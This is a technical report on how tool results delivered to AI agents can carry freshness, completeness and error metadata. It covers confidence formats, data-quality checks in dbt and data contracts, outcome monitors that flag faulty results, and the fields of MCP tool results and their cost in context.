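The evidence is thinnest for search. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that estimates a trust score $\tau_i$ for each document and combines it with the normalised similarity $s_i$:

$$r_i = \alpha\,\tau_i + (1 - \alpha)\,s_i$$

The prompt contains the documents with the highest $r_i$, each with its trust score, and an instruction to rely more on documents with higher scores. The trust score thus affects the answer through both the choice of documents and the prompt. Measuring the effect of showing the scores in the prompt would require keeping the same documents in the same order and only adding or removing the scores.

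Without such a test, showing raw similarity scores to an agent seems unwise. Shapira and colleagues found that models follow a source more often when its stated accuracy is higher, so a model might treat a similarity of 0.83 as an accuracy of 83%, though this is a conjecture. The tool can easily avoid the risk by returning the rank and the matching text instead.

### Numbers, bands, marks and alternatives

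A tool can express the same doubt about a character in several ways, and the evidence for each is uneven.

| Form | Example | Evidence from these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Raw number | `8[0.80]` | Helped a specially trained speech model on two of three test sets |
| Band | "low confidence" | Untested |
| Marked span | "character 8 is doubtful" | Did worse than no marks in one speech test and one OCR test |
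| Alternatives | "8 or 3" | Small gain for GPT-3.5 with a worked example, loss without one |
| Filter outside the model | Only doubtful text goes to the model | Limited the damage in speech but did not always prevent it |

A band such as "high confidence" might suit a model that has never seen a particular recogniser's scores, because the tool's author can set the boundaries from measured error rates. But a band doesn't give the model the probability it needs to decide whether to recheck a result. If an error would lose $50, an account number with a 3% chance of being wrong is worth checking, yet a tool might well label it "high confidence".

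The poor results for marks and alternatives may not apply to the refund form. In those experiments the model had to work out the right words from context, and for an account number there is no context to use. Nothing in the surrounding text shows whether the eighth character is an 8 or a 3, so the agent shouldn't try to correct it. The mark only has to tell the agent, or the person it asks, where to look:

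```json
{
  "account": "PX40718823150094K267",
  "chance_all_correct": 0.80,
  "calibrated_on": "2,000 refund forms, August 2026",
  "doubtful": [{"position": 8, "read": "8", "or": "3"}],
  "image": "form-5512, line 4"
}
```

This design is also a conjecture. A researcher could test it by giving agents the same misread forms with and without the last four fields, then counting the wrong payments and the unnecessary checks.

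## Data contracts and monitors that detect bad results

Data engineers, who maintain the tables behind a company's reports and tools, compare new data with what usually arrives to catch faults before anyone uses the data. They call this data observability. Their checks normally alert people, but similar checks can test a tool result before an agent reads it.

### Checks on a nightly table

Suppose the parts supplier's stock system loads a file of stock movements every night at 23:30. The file has one row for each sale, delivery and return, and the system uses these rows to update its counts. Engineers commonly look at five aspects of data like this.

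| Aspect | What it covers | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | When the newest rows arrived | Last night's file is missing |
| Volume | How many rows arrived | The file is much shorter than usual |
| Schema | Which columns exist and what type they have | Quantities arrive as text |
| Distribution | Whether the values look normal | Returns jump from 2% of rows to 30% |
| Lineage | Which tables depend on this one | The stock counts used a faulty file |

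A program can test the first four. *Checks & Validators* from DQX describes a test that computes a number, such as a row count or the share of missing values, and compares it with an accepted range. Lineage is a map of dependencies that shows which other tables and tools used the faulty rows when a test fails.

Take the volume check. The movements table usually gains 10,000 rows a night, with a standard deviation of 400, and one night it gains 8,100. The check expresses the gap in standard deviations:

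$$z = \frac{8{,}100 - 10{,}000}{400} = -4.75$$

If the nightly totals followed a normal distribution, a load this small would happen by chance about once in a million nights. A public holiday could also explain it, so the check should compare each night with similar nights.

A typical threshold is three standard deviations, which accepts anything from 8,800 to 11,200 rows. If row counts are normally distributed, 0.27% of sound loads would fall outside that range. A company that checks 200 tables a night would get a false alarm about every second night. A tighter threshold would catch smaller faults but raise more false alarms.

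Several faulty loads would pass this check:

- Hull's 300 rows are missing. The total is 9,700, which is only 0.75 deviations low.
- The system loads Monday's file again on Tuesday. The number of rows is normal, but all of them are old.
- The file lacks 1,900 rows and contains another 1,900 twice.
- One site starts to record boxes instead of single units. Every row arrives, with the wrong quantity.

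A count per warehouse would catch the first fault, a search for duplicates would catch the second and third, and a distribution check might catch the fourth. None of these checks would detect that a worker had miscounted a shelf.

Faulty loads can also make the check less sensitive if they enter its history. If the 8,100-row night goes into a 30-night history, the standard deviation rises from 400 to about 520. A later load of 8,500 rows would then be 2.8 standard deviations below the mean instead of 3.75, and it would pass. The history should leave out loads that turned out to be faulty.

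### Warning and error thresholds in dbt

Many companies build their tables with a program called dbt, which includes a freshness test with two thresholds. dbt Labs' *freshness* explains the settings. For the movements table they could be:

```yaml
freshness:
  warn_after: {count: 25, period: hour}
  error_after: {count: 36, period: hour}
loaded_at_field: loaded_at
```

The program finds the latest value in the `loaded_at` column and subtracts it from the current time. If Monday night's load works and Tuesday night's fails, a test at 06:00 on Wednesday finds that the newest row is 30.5 hours old and gives a warning. Tests run from 11:30 onward give an error. The thresholds have to fit the loading schedule. With the 12-hour warning threshold in dbt Labs' example, a table that loads once a night would cause a warning every afternoon.

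Like a time to live, these limits reflect what the provider considers acceptable. The test can miss old data because it measures the time since loading, not since the count, and uses only the newest row. If Leeds sends its file and Hull does not, the whole table looks fresh. As a partial remedy, dbt Labs shows a query that ignores any day with 2,000 rows or fewer, so that a few stray rows can't make an old table look new.

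When a table is too old, dbt reports a warning or an error, exits with a failure code, and writes the outcome to a file, according to dbt Labs' *About dbt source command*. An engineer or a scheduling program can react to these signals, but the agent still receives 142 with no sign that the table is too old unless someone connects the file to the stock tool.

### Data contracts

The engineer who sets a threshold has to know what the users of the data need, and a data contract records those needs. The *Open Data Contract Standard (ODCS)* (2025), from the Linux Foundation project Bitol, defines a data contract as an agreement between a data producer and its consumers. The standard specifies a file that both people and programs can read, which covers the schema, quality rules, service levels and responsible people, among other things.

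Bitol's *Data Quality* lists four kinds of quality rule. A rule can be plain text, a metric from a standard library, a database query, or a check in the format of a particular product. Only the last three can run as they stand. The library's row count covers a whole table, so a rule about one night's rows needs a query:

```yaml
quality:
  - type: sql
    query: SELECT COUNT(*) FROM movements
           WHERE load_date = CURRENT_DATE
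    mustBeBetween: [8800, 11200]
```

A data contract can catch only the problems its rules cover. Data Contract CLI is a program that tests data against contracts, and a sample in its manual, *Define your Quality Rules*, requires more than zero rows and no missing order totals. Both the 8,100-row load and a single row with an order total would pass that test.

Version 3.1.0 of the standard, from December 2025, lets a contract include a schedule for checking service levels, such as how soon data arrives and how complete it is. In Bitol's example, data must be available within four hours, and a program checks this every two hours. A breach could therefore go unnoticed for almost two hours, and an agent could act on the data in the meantime.

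A check can also fail to run. *Review results*, from the data-quality software maker Soda, distinguishes a failed check from an "error", in which the software could not evaluate the check. Bitol is drafting a common format for results with six outcomes: pass, fail, warn, error, skip and unknown. This format can show that something was not checked, which a simple `stale: false` cannot. Bitol's *Open Standards for Product-Oriented Data Engineering & Management* warns against using the draft in production systems for now.

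The current version of the contract standard, 3.2.0, adds context blocks that tell AI agents how they may and may not use the data. *ODCS v3.2 and ODPS v1.1* (2026) dates the approval of this proposal to May 2026. Such a block describes the table in general, so it can't tell the agent that last night's load was short. For that, the stock tool has to look up the latest check results and add them to its envelope:

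```json
{
  "available": 142,
  "checks": {
    "freshness": "pass",
    "volume": "fail: 8,100 movements, usually 10,000",
    "duplicates": "not checked"
  }
}
```

### Catalogue metadata and the choice of tables

Companies often keep descriptions, quality measures and lineage in a data catalogue, which analysts search when they need a table. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (Zhang, Arık and colleagues, 2026) adapts such a catalogue for agents. Its system, Metadata Reasoner, takes an analytical question and selects the smallest set of tables that can answer it.

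Each table the agent finds comes with metadata that summarizes its columns, value ranges and period. If the agent is still unsure, it can call tools that compute exact statistics for a column, check whether a table contains a particular value, or measure how well two tables match. The researchers tested each part with Gemini 3.8 Flash on 104 tasks from KramaBench, a benchmark with up to about 1,500 tables per subject. The F1 score in the results below combines the share of necessary tables that the agent found with the share of its chosen tables that were necessary.

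| What the agent could use | F1 score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 82.3% | 7.0 |
| Search and attached summaries | 85.5% | 6.8 |
| Search and metadata tools | 83.5% | 10.6 |
| All three | 88.6% | 8.0 |

On their own, the metadata tools helped much less than the summaries did and required more steps. Zhang and colleagues explain that an agent without a summary doesn't know what to verify and probes by trial and error.

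The wording of a description also affects whether a search finds the right table. Catalogues often contain nearly identical tables, such as two forecasts that cover different days. When a model wrote descriptions that emphasised how each table differed from similar tables, a search found 70.7% of the necessary tables in its first five results, compared with 62.1% with ordinary summaries.

In a second test, the team filled five databases with incomplete, duplicated and damaged copies of their tables. Over 758 questions, the agent never chose a bad copy, while a plain vector search often returned them. But the metadata described the defects, for example with the description "Injected random NULLs" and a table name ending in `_nulls`. This is good evidence that an agent will avoid a table clearly labelled as damaged. The researchers did not repeat the test without the labels, so it doesn't show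 that the agent could recognise a damaged table on its own.

### Contracts for tool results

A person or program has to detect a defect in a result before a tool can label it. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah) describes software that learns what normal tool results look like and adds a note to any result that breaks the pattern. The paper calls the learned rules outcome contracts.

Software mines the rules from runs in which no tool failed. It considers each tool separately and accepts a rule only if there are enough samples and all of them obey it.

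| Rule | Evidence required | Violation in a stock tool |
|---|---|---|
| Known fields and types | Pattern across the clean runs | `available` contains text |
| The result repeats an argument | 2 calls | A query for part M8-0417 returns M8-0471 |
| The number is above zero | 3 samples | −3 units available |
| The value belongs to a small set | 4 samples with at most 8 different values | The status is "undefined" |
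| Two numbers fit a straight line | 4 samples with at least 3 different values | 10 boxes of 12 contain 142 units |
| One date does not precede another | 2 samples | A delivery comes before its order |

The software mined 15,041 rules from 400 tasks in under two seconds, with no model calls. To keep the test fair, the researchers split the tasks into five groups and checked each group with rules mined from the other four.

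Rules learned from examples can raise false alarms and miss stale data. If no clean run involved an out-of-stock part, the software would learn that stock is always above zero and flag a true zero as an error. And if 142 is yesterday's count of the right part, it breaks no rule in the table.

After each tool call, the monitor checks the result. If it finds no violation, the agent receives the result unchanged. Otherwise the agent receives the original result together with a note, which for a stock tool might be:

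```json
{
  "tool_result": {"part": "M8-0417", "available": -3},
  "outcome_contract": {
    "status": "inconsistent",
    "violation": {
      "tool": "get_stock",
      "property": "nonpositive_value",
      "path": "available",
      "expected": "above 0",
      "observed": -3
    },
    "admissible_recovery_tools": [
      "get_stock", "get_warehouse_count"
    ]
  }
}
```

The last field lists tools that might supply a correct value, including the one that returned the suspicious result, since a second call may work. The monitor takes the others from a public list of substitutes and includes only tools that the agent can already use. The note is advisory and doesn't block any action, so the agent can follow it, ignore it or do something else.

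### Results with injected faults

Panthi and Abdelfattah ran the main test on 80 tasks from ToolMaze, the benchmark of failing tools that Woo and colleagues also used. Every task contained a fault that produced no error message. Each model attempted each task once with the monitor and once without it.

| Model | Completed without monitor | Completed with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 of 80 | 27 of 80 |
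| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 of 80 | 23 of 80 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 3 of 80 | 15 of 80 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 5 of 80 | 25 of 80 |
| All four | 35 of 320 | 90 of 320 |

The monitor raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1%, a gain of 17.2 percentage points (95% interval: 11.3 to 23.4). It turned 62 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures, but 230 of the 320 attempts still failed. In a separate test, a fifth model, MiniMax M3, improved from 5 to 20.

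In both conditions, the prompt already told the models to consider whether returned data was coherent and usable. Letting the two DeepSeek models reason at length did not replace the notes either. They completed 27 of 160 attempts without the monitor, the same total as before, and 55 with the monitor.

The second test used a simulated online shop from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The researchers applied two faults to each of 50 tasks. One gave an order a nonexistent status, and the other changed the amounts so that the payment no longer matched the price of the items.

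| Fault | V4 Flash without monitor | V4 Flash with monitor | Change for V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible order status | 6 of 50 | 20 of 50 | +18 points |
| Payment does not match items | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | +6 points |

For the payment fault, V4 Flash gained nine tasks with the monitor and lost nine others, and the change for V4 Pro could easily be chance. The monitor may help more when a fault does more harm. An impossible status made most attempts fail, which left many for the monitor to rescue, whereas 70% succeeded despite the wrong payment. The monitor also made no net difference in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, where V4 Flash completed 25 of 32 tasks with or without it. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

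A separate test compared the monitor with a second model that reviews the agent's calls before they run. On 80 other ToolMaze tasks with two models, agents completed 29 of 160 attempts unaided, 35 with the reviewer and 53 with the monitor. The monitor added 7% to the cost and the reviewer added 498%. The test setup somewhat favored the monitor, since a reviewer that acts before a call can't see that call's faulty result.

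### Clean runs and real incidents

The injected faults suited the monitor, because many broke rules of the kinds it can learn. On tasks without faults, it can only do nothing or interfere. In 114 pairs of runs without faults, agents completed 74 tasks both with and without it. It raised 16 false alarms, which affected 14 runs. Five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but a false alarm could plausibly lead an agent to abandon a good result.

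To test the monitor on more realistic faults, the researchers had someone who had not seen its rules write eight types of fault from a published list of failures in a working agent system. With V4 Flash, the monitor detected 35 of 76 faults, or 46%. With V4 Pro it detected 45%. In the audit of ToolMaze's own faults, it had detected almost 80%. The types differed greatly:

| Type of fault | Detected (V4 Flash) |
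|---|---|
| Swallowed execution error | 10 of 10 |
| Values shifted into the wrong fields | 8 of 10 |
| Outdated state | 7 of 10 |
| HTTP error without its cause | 3 of 9 |
| Error page returned as content | 3 of 10 |
| Fabrication from polluted context | 3 of 10 |
| One identifier replaced by another | 1 of 9 |
| Truncated output | 0 of 8 |

The monitor never detected truncation, presumably because the beginning of a text still looks like a normal text. It therefore can't replace a truncation flag.

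With these faults, agents completed about two thirds of the tasks without the notes, and adding the notes made no difference to that rate. But the completion rate doesn't capture all the harm. Among the runs without notes where the researchers could trace the corrupted value, it reached a later call or the final answer in about a fifth, and most of those runs still counted as successes.

The researchers also ran the detector on recorded responses from 427 public tools, and it flagged 0.8% of the responses it tested. One flagged response was marked as successful but contained an error message from a flight-data service. Most flags were for unexpected fields, which are often harmless, and nobody checked every case, so the 0.8% is not a fault rate.

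### Which part of the note helps

A note from the monitor has two parts, a warning and a list of recovery tools. To separate their effects, Panthi and Abdelfattah had every tool result, faulty or not, carry a fixed warning that it might be unreliable and needed checking. One version included the list of tools and one did not. Two models attempted the same 57 faulty tasks in each condition.

| Added to every result | V4 Flash | V4 Pro | Total |
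|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 of 57 | 12 of 57 | 29 of 114 |
| Warning | 14 of 57 | 16 of 57 | 30 of 114 |
| Warning and list of tools | 19 of 57 | 24 of 57 | 43 of 114 |

The warning alone had almost no effect, and restoring the list of substitute tools added 11.4 points (95% interval 2.6 to 20.2). The list gave agents new information, because none of the 270 tool descriptions named a substitute. The experiment did not test the list without the warning, so agents might do just as well if the tool descriptions named the substitutes from the start. For the stock tool, either approach would tell the agent which other tool can confirm a count.

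Other comparisons found no benefit from making the notes more specific or delivering them sooner. Agents completed 40 of 114 tasks when the note named the exact violation and 43 when it gave only the general warning. The list was included in both cases. In another experiment, agents completed 33 tasks when the monitor attached each note to the faulty result and 32 when it held the note back and attached it to the next normal result.

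Detail and timing may still matter. With 114 pairs, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 18 points. For each payment-fault comparison in the shop, which has 50 pairs, the difference would have to be 23 points. If an exact description of the fault added ten points, the study would probably miss it. The list's 11.4-point effect is also below 18 points, so detecting it took some luck, and the true effect may well be smaller.

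The timing experiment also raises doubts about how much the detector contributes. Agents that received a warning and a list with every result completed 46 of 114 tasks, compared with 33 when the detector controlled the timing. The detector's clear advantage is that it reduced notes from about 600 per model to between 80 and 91. This reduction could matter more on tasks without faults, where every note is a false alarm, than in an experiment where every task contains a fault.

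### How common faults have to be

The value of a monitor therefore depends on how many tasks contain a fault. Let $\pi$ be that share, $g$ the gain in completion on faulty tasks and $h$ the loss on clean ones. The net effect is

$$\pi g - (1 - \pi)h$$

The best estimates are a gain of 17.2 points and no loss, so the net effect is never negative. If only 1% of tasks contain a fault, however, it is just 0.17 points. The clean runs are also compatible with a loss of up to 5.26 points, and the ToolMaze results with a gain as low as 11.25. With those two values, the monitor breaks even at

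$$\pi = \frac{5.26}{11.25 + 5.26} \approx 0.32$$

In this unfavourable case, the monitor would help only if about a third of all tasks contained a fault, far more than most working systems are likely to have. The estimate of harm is imprecise because it rests on 114 pairs of clean runs. A company could narrow it cheaply by running the monitor on many more ordinary tasks before relying on it.

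## What agent tool protocols can carry

Like an age or a completeness flag, a monitor's note can affect an agent only if it reaches the model. The tool and the harness often have different developers, so they need a shared format for results. MCP provides one. An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client, which is part of the harness, calls them and receives the results. The current revision of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, lets tool authors send any metadata they want, but it has no standard field for the age of a stock count or for a missing warehouse. It also lets the client make most decisions about what the model sees.

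### The fields of a tool result

The fields come from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and from the schema that Model Context Protocol publishes with it.

| Field | Required | Meaning | Must the client pass it to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `resultType` | Yes | `complete`, or `input_required` if the server needs more input | No |
| `content` | Yes | A list of blocks, such as text, images or files | No, but it should pass on tool errors |
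| `structuredContent` | Only if the tool has an output schema | Data as JSON | No |
| `isError` | No | Whether the call ended in an error | No, but it should pass on tool errors |
| `audience`, `priority`, `lastModified` | No | Notes on a single content block | No |
| `_meta` | No | Additional data for clients and servers | No |

An output schema is the server's description of the data in `structuredContent`. If a tool has one, the server must return data that fits it, and the client should check that it does. A stock tool's schema can require the time of the count, so that a result without it fails the check, but the check can't show whether the time is correct. A server that returns `structuredContent` should also include the same JSON as text in `content`, for clients that read only text.

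If `isError` is absent, the client treats the call as successful. The field has only two values, so it can't indicate that two warehouses answered and Hull did not. A server should use `isError` for errors in running the tool, including invalid arguments. An unknown tool or a malformed request causes a protocol error, which is a separate message with a numeric code. The client should show the model errors reported with `isError` and may show it protocol errors, so the model may never see the server's explanation of a protocol error.

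The three annotations apply to content blocks, so `structuredContent` can't carry them. `audience` marks a block as intended for the user, the assistant or both. A client could reasonably omit user-only blocks from the prompt, so a warning to the agent needs the value `assistant`. `priority` runs from 0 for optional data to 1 for data that is effectively required. A harness could use it to decide what to cut from a long result, but it doesn't have to.

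`lastModified` is the closest thing MCP has to an age field for tool results. The schema defines it as the time the resource was last modified, but one of its examples is the time someone attached the resource. The stock count could have been last modified on Monday evening and attached on Tuesday morning, so the field has the same ambiguity as `timestamp`.

The `_meta` field can hold almost anything. MCP reserves some key names and recommends that developers start their own with a reversed domain name, such as `com.example/`. One reserved key gives the name and version of the server software. The server reports these details itself and nobody verifies them, so they are no substitute for provenance.

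As of late November 2026, Model Context Protocol's list of changes since July contained only two minor changes, neither affecting tool results. A roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) schedules the next release for 30 March 2027 instead of December 2026. Many programs will use older revisions for some time. For example, the official TypeScript SDK uses the July revision only if the developer turns it on, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

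### What clients pass to the model

The specification leaves the choice open, so clients differ. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey from June 2026, examined the source code of 18 open-source projects. These count as 19 clients because one project's Python and .NET versions behave differently.

| What the model receives | Clients | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only `content` | 10 | Cline, Gemini CLI, LibreChat |
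| `structuredContent` if the result has it | 4 | Codex, VS Code |
| Both | 4 | OpenCode, Kilo Code |
| Whichever of the two contains data | 1 | Hermes Agent |

Suppose the stock tool returns the text "142 available" and puts the time of the count only in `structuredContent`. In Gemini CLI, the model receives 142 but not the time. If the tool instead adds a warning about Hull only to the text, the model in Codex does not receive it. The metadata has to be in both places, but some clients will then send everything to the model twice. In the text, it should be in the first block, because the survey found that CrewAI reads only that one.

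The survey does not cover `_meta` or the annotations. Clients that extract the text or the structured data drop these outer fields, while clients that convert the whole result to text presumably include them. A tool author can't rely on either behavior, so `_meta` is a poor place for anything the model needs. The survey also excludes closed-source clients because their code could not be checked.

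Server developers may have little reason to add structured data while so many clients ignore it. *Client survey* reports that the 22 popular servers in its companion study overwhelmingly return only `content`.

### ttlMs and cacheScope

The July revision added two caching fields. `ttlMs` is a time to live in milliseconds. `cacheScope` is `public` if a shared cache may give the response to any user, and `private` if only requests with the same authorisation may reuse it. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* requires both fields when a server describes itself, lists its tools, prompts or resources, or returns the content of a resource (a file or other data with its own address). It does not require them for the results of tool calls.

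McCaffrey (2026) proposed the fields in *TTL for List Results*, pointing out that a client could not tell a tool list that changes once a day from one that changes every second. HTTP has headers for this, but MCP programs on the same computer can exchange text without HTTP, so the fields are part of the message itself.

A client treats a response as fresh while

$$\text{now} < t_{\text{received}} + \text{ttlMs}$$

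The clock starts when the client receives the response, and there is no counterpart to HTTP's `Age` field for time that has already passed. Suppose the parts supplier offers its price list as a resource, and the server returns a stored copy that is 240 seconds old. The supplier wants clients to use prices for at most 300 seconds. If the server sends a `ttlMs` of 300,000, the client may treat the list as fresh for another 300 seconds, until the prices are

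$$240 + 300 = 540 \text{ seconds old}$$

To keep to the limit, the server has to subtract the age and send the remaining 60 seconds, or 60,000 milliseconds. A shared gateway between server and client should do the same. If the gateway stores a new price list for 299 seconds and then passes it on with the original `ttlMs`, the client may use the prices until they are 599 seconds old.

If a client tries to refresh an expired response and fails, it may keep using the old one. The server can't use either field to forbid this, as it can with `must-revalidate` in HTTP, and there is no standard field for telling the model that the client reused an expired response.

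Long lists come in pages, and the freshness of each page is timed separately. MCP does not guarantee that the pages are consistent with each other. If the supplier deletes a data sheet after the client has read the first page, the remaining entries may move up by one, and the client may miss the entry that moved from the second page to the first. A client that needs a consistent list should start again from the first page, though another change during the second attempt could cause the same problem.

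The schema allows extra fields, so a stock tool could add `ttlMs` to its results, but no client has to act on it. The tool could also return a link to a resource containing the count. When the client reads that resource, the response must include `ttlMs`. Even then, the client uses the value to manage its cache and doesn't have to show it to the model.

### openWorldHint

`openWorldHint` describes whether a tool may interact with outside entities. In the schema's example, a web search has an open world and a memory tool does not. The hint doesn't indicate how an agent should read an empty result, though its name might suggest that. It is part of the tool's description, so it is the same for every result.

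The open-world hint is independent of the open-world assumption. The clinic's allergy tool reads only an internal database, so its hint should be false, but an empty list still leaves the patient's allergies unknown. The hint should be true for a tool that checks an airline's website, but if the airline publishes its complete timetable there, a flight that isn't listed does not exist.

Clients must also treat such hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this rule as a compromise that lets each client decide how much weight to give the hints.

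### An audit of MCP errors

Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, tested how much software can learn from an MCP error without interpreting its text. He randomly drew 54 of 16,699 code repositories from the official MCP registry, with a fixed number from each type of distribution. Fifteen advertised a server reachable over the internet. Ten of these servers worked, and he induced 21 failures on them.

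Mehan used only harmless requests. Ten of the responses in his sample came from calls to tools that did not exist, seven from arguments of the wrong type sent to tools that seemed only to read data, and three from values of the right type that could not be valid. One more was an authentication failure. He judged each response twice, first from typed fields such as `isError` and the error code, then with the text as well.

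| What the response shows | Typed fields only | With text |
|---|---|---|
| The call failed | 18 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| The general kind of response needed | 8 | 19 |
| The cause | 0 | 19 |
| Which tool, argument or credential to fix | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when a repeat is safe | 0 | 0 |

In the three cases that the typed fields missed, the text described a failure but the result was formatted as a success. Eight of the others were protocol errors with the code −32602, five for unknown tools and three for invalid arguments, so the code showed that the request needed correcting but not what was wrong with it. The July revision puts invalid arguments under `isError`, but these servers used earlier revisions.

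The typed column has a zero for causes largely because the specification has no standard field for the cause of a tool error. The text usually gave the cause, and a language model can read it, so the gap matters most for a harness that decides without the model whether to repeat a call. The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence about servers in general, because the probes excluded rate limits, timeouts and half-finished operations, where information about repeating a call matters most. Mehan coded all the responses himself and saw them only after the official Python software kit had processed them. The audit covered only ten servers, so it shows that these gaps exist but not how common they are.

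He also looked at how servers construct errors and found 12 places in the sampled repositories' code that set `isError`. Seven added ordinary prose and five put JSON inside the text, but none used a standard code for the cause.

In a small test with two local models, adding a code for the cause did not help them choose the right kind of response. Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters, made the preferred choice in 42 of 105 trials without the code and 39 with it. When the message gave the recommended action, the model made that choice in 95 trials if the message was in JSON and 105 if it was in prose. Those last two figures mainly show that the model followed instructions. A frontier model might make better use of a code.

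### Other formats for tool results

The main model APIs define how a harness returns a result to the model, so they apply after the MCP client has received the result from the server. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, covers requests from one agent to another. Its results belong to a task that has a status.

| Format | Place for the data | Sign of an error | Place for metadata |
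|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | `content`, `structuredContent` | `isError` | Annotations, `_meta` or the data |
| Anthropic | `content` | `is_error` | The data |
| OpenAI | `output` | Text in the output | The data |
| Google Gemini | `response`, a JSON object | An `error` key in the object | The data |
| A2A | Artifacts, such as text or files | Task status, such as "failed" or "rejected" | `metadata` fields or the data |

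OpenAI's format has no error flag, so the wording of the output has to show that a call failed. Woo and colleagues note that OpenAI's Agents SDK turns an exception in a tool into a message to the model, and that the developer can change the function that writes this message.

A2A has the most detailed task status, which can show, for example, that a task needs authentication or more input. The status timestamp records when the status changed, not when the underlying data was collected (for example, when stock was counted).

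None of these formats has a standard field for the age or completeness of an ordinary tool result. Anthropic's search-result blocks require a source, but they only cover retrieved passages. In every format, the most dependable place for metadata is in the result text, next to the data it describes, because a harness that forwards the data will usually forward the text around it.

### The stock count as an MCP result

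The following response to a tool call is valid under the July revision. Hull did not answer, and the other warehouses have 142 units.

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "{\"status\":\"found\",\"complete\":false,\"sites_failed\":[\"Hull\"],\"counted_at\":\"2026-10-05T18:00:00Z\",\"fetched_at\":\"2026-10-06T09:14:00Z\",\"source\":\"shelf scan\",\"available\":142}",
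        "annotations": {
          "audience": ["assistant"],
          "priority": 1,
          "lastModified": "2026-10-05T23:30:00Z"
        }
      }
    ],
    "structuredContent": {
      "status": "found",
      "complete": false,
      "sites_failed": ["Hull"],
      "counted_at": "2026-10-05T18:00:00Z",
      "fetched_at": "2026-10-06T09:14:00Z",
      "source": "shelf scan",
      "available": 142
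    },
    "isError": false,
    "_meta": {
      "com.example/provenance_id": "stock-88213"
    }
  }
}
```

| Fields | Who defines them |
|---|---|
| `resultType`, `content`, `structuredContent`, `isError`, `_meta` and the three annotations | MCP |
| Everything inside `structuredContent`, and its copy in the text | The supplier (local convention) |
| `com.example/provenance_id` | The supplier (local convention), following MCP's rules for key names |

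Another server might write `as_of` instead of `counted_at`, or use `complete` to mean the call had finished, so the tool's description should explain the fields this server uses. The description is a good place for this because the model reads it before calling the tool. The output schema can make these fields required, but it should allow `available` to be null so the tool doesn't have to return a number when the status is `unknown`.

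The provenance identifier is in `_meta` because only an auditor's software needs it. Some projects already use `_meta` similarly. In lvlup-sw's *MCP Integration*, every tool response includes the version of the underlying data model in `_meta` so that a client can discard its stored schemas when the version changes.

Current proposals for standard fields mostly concern errors. Mehan describes three:

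- An open issue in the MCP project, number 3003, asks for a structured error object with its own schema.
- SERF, a proposed error format, includes the category of an error, whether and when to call again, and an ordered list of actions. Its claims about better recovery are still untested.
- The Ad Context Protocol already puts an `adcp_error` object in `structuredContent`, with a recovery class and limits on retries.

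A separate draft, SEP-1913, would add annotations for trust and sensitivity. It was one of five open proposals on annotations in March 2026. An interest group works on tool annotations, but it can only make recommendations, according to Model Context Protocol. The three error proposals would help a harness decide whether to call the stock tool again after a failure, but they would not standardise `counted_at` or `sites_failed` in successful calls.

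## What metadata costs in context and attention

Even if every server used the same names for fields such as `counted_at` and `sites_failed`, the model would still have to read them. The developer pays for a field's tokens every time the model reads the conversation. The field may also take up context that data could have used and draw the model's attention away from the rest of the result. The money and context used are easy to calculate, but the evidence on attention is mostly indirect.

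### A budget for 50 records

Suppose the stock tool returns 50 parts, and each record includes the time of the count, the time of the fetch, the source and the outcome of a check. At about 12 tokens per field, the metadata takes

$$50 \times 4 \times 12 = 2{,}400 \text{ tokens}$$

If all the records have the same source, times and check outcome, a single header of about 60 tokens can say the same thing.

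Every later request includes the result again. Over 20 requests, the metadata on every record adds 48,000 input tokens to the task, and the header adds 1,200. The same fields add far fewer tokens if the agent looks up the stock just before it answers.

A harness can reduce the number of turns by clearing old results. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025) describes this as one of the safest ways to shorten a conversation, because an agent seldom needs an old raw result again. But if the agent has already written "we have 142 in stock" in its own message, clearing the result removes the time of the count and leaves the number.

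Metadata rarely fills a context window. For example, 2,400 tokens of metadata take up 1.2% of a 200,000-token window. Metadata displaces data mainly where a harness limits the size of a single result. In the earlier example of a 2,000-character limit, 34 rows of 50 characters fitted below the header. Adding four metadata fields to every row would take roughly 150 more characters per row, and only 8 rows would fit.

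### What prompt caching changes

With prompt caching, the model's provider stores its computations for the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later request begins with exactly the same text. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the metadata on every record costs as much over 20 requests as

$$2{,}400 + 19 \times 240 = 6{,}960$$

ordinary tokens, instead of 48,000. The header costs as much as 174.

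The discount applies only if the cache still holds the text. When Petrova and colleagues tested models on lists of files, the cache hit rate was 66.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. They sent their requests in batches, and the cache kept text for five minutes by default, so the rates may differ for an agent that makes one call after another.

Caching is another reason to give absolute times rather than ages. If the harness changes "15 minutes old" to "20 minutes old" in an early result, the provider has to reprocess everything after that point. A field such as `counted_at` never needs updating, and the harness can put the current time at the end of the prompt.

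Caching doesn't reduce the demand on the model's attention, because the model still takes cached tokens into account when it generates new ones. Anthropic describes an "attention budget" that every token uses up. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every token can attend to every other, so *n* tokens have *n*² pairwise relationships. Anthropic reports that recall gets gradually worse as the context grows. This is a reason to keep results short, but it doesn't show how much a particular field affects recall.

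### Longer contexts and accuracy

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), the best-known early study of this problem, found that models use information less reliably when it is near the middle of a long prompt.

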